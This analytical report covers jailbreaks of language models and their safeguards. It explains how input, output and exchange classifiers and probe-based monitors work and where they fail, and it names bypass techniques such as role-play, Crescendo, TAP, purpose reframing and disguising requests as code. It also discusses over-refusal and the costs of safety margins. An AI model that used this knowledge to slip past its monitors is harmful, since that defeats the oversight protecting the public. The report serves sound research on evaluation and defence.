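Each cell gives the ASR and then the weighted rate.

| What the prompt changed | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
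|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2%, 7% | 2%, 7% | 11%, 21% |
| Wording of the request | 3%, 10% | 3%, 8% | 12%, 22% |
| Stated purpose | 7%, 62% | 3%, 45% | 33%, 72% |
| Purpose and form of the answer | 61%, 87% | 24%, 51% | 34%, 78% |
| Purpose and question, now about detecting or investigating the harm | 47%, 82% | 39%, 80% | 33%, 78% |

Altering the spelling or splitting the request into parts worked less well than asking plainly, apparently because the models recognised the trick. Giving a respectable purpose for the request was much more effective. Claiming to want to prevent the harm gave weighted rates of 60–80%, the highest of the four purposes tested.

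Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that defences are weakest at the output, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The prompts aimed at the output also gave a respectable purpose, so the last two rows combine the effects of both changes. The researchers could see only the models' replies and inferred the checkpoints from them. They didn't test a separate filter such as Llama Guard, which might have caught some of the answers.

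Reframing a request can also change its meaning. Asking how to detect a scam may call for much of the same information as asking how to run one, but it has many honest uses. The judge was given the category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check whether an answer served the original goal. The high rates in the last row may therefore include many answers that a model should give.

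### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-tested filters of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which checked both the prompt and the answer.

The developers start by writing a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the system should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The rules include harmless topics so that the classifier learns where the boundary lies.

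Next, a language model without safety training writes many prompts and answers for each rule. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns from many versions of the same content. The developers know which rule each example came from, so they can label it harmful or harmless even after its wording has changed. The training data also includes ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

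The developers then train two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and predicts, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. The output classifier can therefore catch a reframed request that the input classifier missed, though the user may already have seen the beginning of the answer.

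Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. About 183 active participants together spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product.

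The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts. The ASR was 14% for a model with refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even for a model with no safety training, the ASR was only 16%, so much of the apparent resistance to these prompts came from meaning drift. Many attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers no longer gave them what they wanted.

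An improved version of the filters covered only chemical weapons and refused far less often. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few for Anthropic to rule out chance.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Role-play was among the most successful strategies. The participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

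### The 2026 redesign

Further testing showed that an attacker could sometimes get past the two classifiers by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, though the attacks measured also made the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in that context as the model writes it. This makes a disguised answer easier to recognise, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair.

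#### A cheap check before a costly one

The researchers reduced the computation needed by splitting the work between two classifiers. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it doesn't block anything itself.

If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the large one uses 3, and the small one passes 10% of exchanges to the large one, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the large one every time. These are roughly the proportions in Anthropic's system. With other engineering improvements, that system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

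#### Reading the model's internal states

The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's hidden states. At each token, the probe calculates a score, z, and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

z = **w** · **h** + b

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here **h** is a list of the model's hidden states from all its layers, and **w** and b are numbers learned in training. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. The main model already calculates **h** to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needed about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

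A single flag can stop an answer, so one odd token could cause a false alarm. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training:

average score = (z for the current token + z for the previous 15) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 6. On its own, the high-scoring token would give a 99.8% probability of harm. The average score is (−45 + 6) / 16 ≈ −2.4, which gives a probability of about 8%, so the answer continues. In a harmful answer, many neighbouring tokens should score highly, which would keep the average high. The deployed version uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

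Training the probe is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to mark those as harmful too. The researchers therefore gave each position a weight proportional to e raised to its average score. A position that scores 2 then counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −3, since e^5 ≈ 148. As a result, low scores on a harmless opening add almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a large one.

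Probes are well suited to catching reframed requests because a model's hidden states can represent harm even when the model doesn't refuse. Chua and colleagues found that for some requests the harm signal becomes strong only after the answer has begun, but a probe could still stop the answer then. Probes may miss requests disguised as code, because these left little harm signal in the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output, but gives no measurement of this.

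The final system doesn't rely on the probe alone. When the probe flags an exchange, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores it. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On a set of earlier attacks, the probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes.

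### How much do the red-team counts prove?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack them. They counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the counts alone and assume that failures are independent.

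| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | 95% range | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.0–2.8 | 0.050% |

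The rates fall in the expected direction, but the ranges overlap widely. If the exchange classifier were no safer than the pair it replaced, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. For the final system, the figure is about 15%.

The true uncertainty is larger because queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands while developing a single attack. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions between rounds. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that serious failures were rare in all four systems, but weak evidence about which was most secure.

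Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-stage system had also done well in the paid programme, where no single attack drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's record is therefore good evidence that it resists people like those who took part, but a more skilled group might still break it.

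### The cost of false alarms

A small refusal rate can still affect many people. In a million exchanges, a rate of 0.38% means 3,800 flags and a rate of 0.05% means 500. The 500 include any real attacks that the system stopped, so the number of false alarms may be slightly lower.

The new design blocked 0.05% of traffic during a month of use, about a third less than the 0.073% that the older design refused when the researchers rebuilt it for the 2026 comparison. Anthropic describes the improvement as an 87% drop from 0.38%, but this exaggerates it because the 0.38% was the rise in refusals in a small sample from 2025. The reduction in computing was much clearer, since the final system needed only 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one.

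Most flags may be false even when the filter is accurate. Suppose 10 of every million exchanges are real attacks, and the filter flags 500 exchanges per million, including all 10 attacks. The other 490 flags, or 98%, would be false alarms. A provider that automatically closed every flagged account would therefore punish mostly innocent users.

False alarms are also unevenly spread across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of exchanges concerned chemistry or biology and all 500 flags were in that group, 5% of those exchanges would be flagged. A chemist could find the product frustrating even though the overall rate looked negligible.

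### Why the weapons results do not carry over to other harms

Rules are comparatively easy to write for chemical and biological weapons, because few people legitimately need to ask a chatbot for the most dangerous details. Cybersecurity is harder, because even reading both sides of an exchange may not reveal whether the user is a penetration tester or a criminal. In Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's tests, the weighted rates were 54–67% for cyberattacks and 27–49% for violence and weapons, although only four of the original requests fell in the second category. Results for newer filters, such as Claude Fable 5's classifiers, therefore need to be considered separately for each domain.

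Covering more subjects also tends to cause more false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues used their improved method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, well above the 0.38-point rise for chemical weapons alone. If a developer added 20 filters that each flagged a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would flag 1%, or 10,000 of every million exchanges.

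How much a filter helps also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who gets only some of them right will probably fail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a fraudster who needs only one convincing email would still have a 60% chance of getting it. A filter that prevents universal jailbreaks could therefore greatly reduce the risk from weapons but do much less to stop fraud.

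## How well do deployed systems hold, and how serious is one jailbreak?

Attackers face a complete product, usually a trained model surrounded by the developer's filters and monitoring. In 2026, several outside groups ran the same attacks against competing models and found very large differences between companies. In June, the US government restricted a leading model because of one reported bypass, which started an argument about how to judge the seriousness of a single jailbreak.

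### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, compared leading models from four companies in June and July 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

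The team collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, including roles, stories, false claims of authority and encodings. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for 500 more. Running every attack on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team screened the attacks first. In each domain, an attack had to succeed on four of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones, before the team ran it on the full set of 72.

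A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the original request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks, which should exclude most cases of meaning drift. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

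| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low because the judge missed some successful attacks. If an attack worked on 90% of requests and the judge missed 23.6% of those successes, its measured success rate would be about 69%, too low for the team to count it.

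The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, and nobody broke either model at that price. Even after a thousand failures, a success rate of about 0.3% can't be ruled out. All the costs are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, which is a stronger claim than the technical report makes. The report gives $58 as the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and even the attacks chosen by experts included none that was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

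A model with no universal jailbreaks can still give some harmful answers. In Franco's test of Fable 5, TAP, an attack that revises its prompts based on the model's replies, succeeded on about 5% of requests. He counted individual answers across ten categories of harm, whereas FAR.AI counted only methods that worked on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, where developers have put the most effort into safeguards.

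### One message or several

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a May 2026 report from Cisco's AI security team, compared 15 closed models from five companies. It tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several messages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for six of the 15.

| Model | ASR, one message | ASR, several messages |
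|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The ranking differs considerably between the two columns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did no better than Grok against single prompts but had the lowest rate of all 15 against longer attacks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but longer attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4.

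However, the difference between the columns doesn't isolate the effect of extra messages. An attacker with several messages could start with the same prompt as in the single-message test, so having more messages can't make the attacker less successful. The Nova result must therefore come partly from differences in the prompts, the requests or the scoring, which may also have affected the other models' results.

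Of the five multi-turn strategies, role-play succeeded most often, averaging 30%, and Crescendo least often, at 20%. Among single prompts, gentle paraphrases worked 29% of the time. These rates are higher than an ordinary mix of attacks would produce, because Cisco deliberately included prompts known to work well.

Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok. It made little difference to Qwen3 in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play study, so the benefit seems to depend on the model or the attack. Customers who turn reasoning off to get faster answers could be making the model less safe without knowing it.

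Cisco tested models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might have. The test covered mild harms, such as profanity, as well as serious ones. An 11% rate on this test therefore can't be compared with FAR.AI's zero.

### Cyber misuse

In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with cyberattacks (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it would help with an attack and was specific enough to act on.

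The worst model was open-weight (anyone can download and run it) and produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Scale AI doesn't name the models, so customers can't use the results to choose between them.

Oathout and colleagues also describe how their testers grade conversations about dual-use work. The testers grade the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then grade how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. If a model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the testers rate the problem as medium when the user asked to check his own code and critical when he named a target.

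This is more informative than grading by subject, and it lets testers penalise a model for refusing legitimate work. But an attacker can claim to own the target's code. Oathout and colleagues tell graders to look past such cover stories to what the request asks for, which is difficult when a legitimate request and an attack differ only in who owns the code.

The test used single messages, but Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way.

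### Results on newer products

The security company Gray Swan publishes results for new models soon after their release. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the following chances that a single jailbreak attempt would succeed on three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

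These rates are low, but at 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan also paid people to attack 24 models in a public contest from 16 to 27 November. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and could switch off some of the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused every time. An ordinary customer would therefore not have noticed that one layer of protection, the model's own refusals, was almost absent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version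 that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. All four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a news article based on GAO's summary.

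GAO's result looks worse than FAR.AI's zeros partly because GAO needed only one usable plan from each product, whereas FAR.AI required one method to work across a whole domain. GAO also tested before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were available.

### Why the rankings differ

Each group measured a different kind of success, and most have a commercial interest in the subject.

| Tester | What it counted | Interest |
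|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Methods that worked on at least 75% of requests in a domain | FAR.AI also red-teams models and promotes its own minimum standard |
| Conley and Chang | Individual attacks, over one message or several | Cisco sells security products |
| Oathout and colleagues | Individual answers that would help an attack | Scale AI sells red teaming |
| Gray Swan | Chance of success in one attempt | A security company |

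A company that sells protection benefits from alarming results, while a company that tests models for developers may not want to offend its clients. These interests don't make the results wrong, but a ranking is more convincing when testers using different methods agree on it. There was some agreement in the summer of 2026. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from another security vendor, ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, in line with FAR.AI's results.

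Rankings also become outdated quickly. A later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 third, above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. A model can also change while keeping the same name, because its developer can adjust the filters. SecureBio now regularly repeats a set of 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

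A ranking based only on attacks would have rated this model as equally safe before and after the change, or as slightly less safe after it. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

### What adaptive attackers do to a defence's score

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and adjusts to it. If a filter blocks 95 of 100 known attacks, its developer can accurately report an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. But an attacker who finds the five that still work can use only those, and may succeed most of the time.

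In FAR.AI's results, combinations chosen by an expert were universal jailbreaks far more often than random ones. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to either model, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Methods that adapt to the target's responses can also succeed where fixed prompts fail. In Franco's tests, TAP succeeded far more often on Opus 4.8 than fixed templates did. Timm and colleagues left such methods out because they cost more to run, although they acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zero success rates they report for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore least informative about the attackers most likely to break those models.

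Outside experts with automated tools have already found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Nobody in the company's paid programme had found these jailbreaks.

Better defences can make adaptive attacks much slower. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute reported that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time they needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. When attackers are skilled, how much time and money a jailbreak takes is therefore a more useful measure than whether one exists.

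Providers can adapt too, by updating a filter after they discover an attack. A test with fixed safeguards leaves out these updates, so it can underestimate the security of a well-monitored product. The provider's response speed is also part of the defence, as it was for Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

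The reasons for the directive are known mostly from parties other than the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the letter cited national security but gave no details, and that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also attributed the restriction to a cybersecurity jailbreak (*AISN #76*). The government may also have been worried about the abilities of new models more generally, since it later asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed that model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

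The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, whose prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says the researchers essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

Anthropic complied but objected, describing the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. In its tests, several less capable models could also find them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. The company argued that if the government recalled models for narrow jailbreaks like this one, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

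These comparisons are good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have obtained from Fable 5, which was more capable than the models in the comparison. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no abilities unique to its strongest model, but a government that learned of the method within three days of release had reason to want that conclusion checked. Most of the public detail also comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

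The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

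The new classifier may have achieved little for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's own tests. The classifier would help more if someone used the method to look for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find.

Outside security specialists focused on how jailbreaks are described and reported. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argued that the industry will never fully solve jailbreaks, so it needs a standard way to describe their severity and decide which to fix first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, wrote that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks.

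#### Does a request to fix code count as a jailbreak?

Suppose a customer gives the bakery's assistant a faulty copy of the secret recipe and asks for corrections. Correcting a recipe is ordinary help, but the assistant can't correct this one without revealing the right version. Similarly, a model can't fix a vulnerability without finding it, and the repair shows where it was.

Whether such a request counts as a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant Fable 5 to withhold. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of which cybersecurity work its classifiers were supposed to allow and which they were supposed to block.

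| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow often, but block a large share |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing | Block |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware or other malware | Block |

By this list, much of what Amazon's researchers obtained was either ordinary help or low-risk work that Fable 5 would sometimes allow. The demonstration is different, because developing exploits is in a category that the classifiers should block. Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work. Security teams do routinely use such demonstrations for defence, but they are high-risk on the company's own list.

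The word "jailbreak" therefore fits the demonstration better than the repairs. In either case, a jailbreak shows only that a safeguard did not work as intended, not that the answer it let through is dangerous.

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For example, a classifier that blocks requests it rates as more than 50% likely to be harmful would allow one it rates at 10%. If the developer lowered the threshold to 5%, the classifier would block that request, even though nine out of ten like it are harmless.

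The margin helps against reframing. An attacker who disguises a harmful request might lower the classifier's estimate from 90% to 30%, which would get past the first threshold but not the second. The margin also means that many successful jailbreaks will be minor, because they obtain only answers that the developer blocked as a precaution. Anthropic puts the known Fable 5 jailbreaks in this group. A wider margin therefore allows more harmless "jailbreaks", so a count of reported bypasses could make a cautious product look less secure.

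Larger safety margins make models less useful to people with legitimate questions. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating. The company planned to block penetration testing and bug-bounty work until it had better ways to confirm who was doing it. Attackers in the Talos logs falsely claimed to be doing this same work, so a model that can't check such claims must either help some criminals or turn away professionals.

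The safety margin was widest for biology, where Fable 5's classifiers at launch blocked almost every question and sent it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. Blocking biology questions let people use Fable 5 for other subjects sooner, but it also sent questions about blood tests and school lessons to the less capable model.

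On 7 August, the company loosened these safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 then diverted biology questions about 85% less often. It still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The size of the reduction suggests that much of the original margin was unnecessary once Anthropic had a more precise classifier. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't report how many it missed. Outsiders can therefore see how much legitimate users gained, but not whether the model became easier to misuse.

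### A severity scale for jailbreaks

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft covers cybersecurity only. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score comes from four criteria:

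- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same method works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

A rater adds the four scores to find a provisional level. The rater can then raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and classes the jailbreak as CJS-0.

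The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the score would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it and the same output would give attackers nothing new.

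Measuring severity this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It would also have helped in June, because the government and Anthropic could have discussed how much Amazon's method added to existing tools instead of whether it was a jailbreak.

#### Where the scale is weak

Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools can excuse poor safeguards. If one company releases a dangerous ability with little protection, jailbreaks that expose the same ability in other companies' models score lower. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a report by FAR.AI, describes one such product, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which low-skill attackers broke 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. Two companies with weak safeguards could each cite the other's product as evidence that jailbreaks of their own added nothing.

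Testers can also easily underestimate capability gain with hindsight. Once they know that a piece of code contains a flaw, they can direct a weaker model to the right place, which makes the flaw much easier to find. Anthropic's posts about Fable 5 don't describe how the company prompted the other models, so readers can't judge how fair that comparison was.

Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same total. One that scored 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three criteria would total 4, as would one that scored 1 on all four. The first might enable a skilled group to carry out a single devastating attack, while the second might be a minor nuisance. The rater could raise the level of the first, but the result would then depend on judgement, which a standard scale is supposed to reduce.

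The draft also gives less weight to jailbreaks that help beginners, because the score for capability gain is highest when a jailbreak speeds up experts. A method that let thousands of unskilled people use well-known attacks might do more total harm than one that helped a few specialists. The scores for breadth and ease of weaponisation would reflect some of that harm, but only if the score for capability gain was above zero.

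Discoverability depends on what attackers know, which is hard to observe. A method that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero, even though a criminal may have found it independently. The score could rise suddenly if someone published the method.

Finally, Anthropic, the scale's main author, has an interest in the results. It proposed the scale after losing sales of a product over a jailbreak. By the company's own account, that jailbreak added almost no capability, so the scale would probably rate it CJS-0. That rating may be right, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to find weaker models that can do the same thing, which would lower the score. Amazon and Google, two of the partners, also sell access to Claude.

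The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed in November with a proposal for a similar rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared system reduces one company's influence, but the forum's members all develop AI models and would benefit from low scores. A fairer test would have independent raters score the same jailbreaks without knowing whose model was involved, then compare their scores with the developer's.
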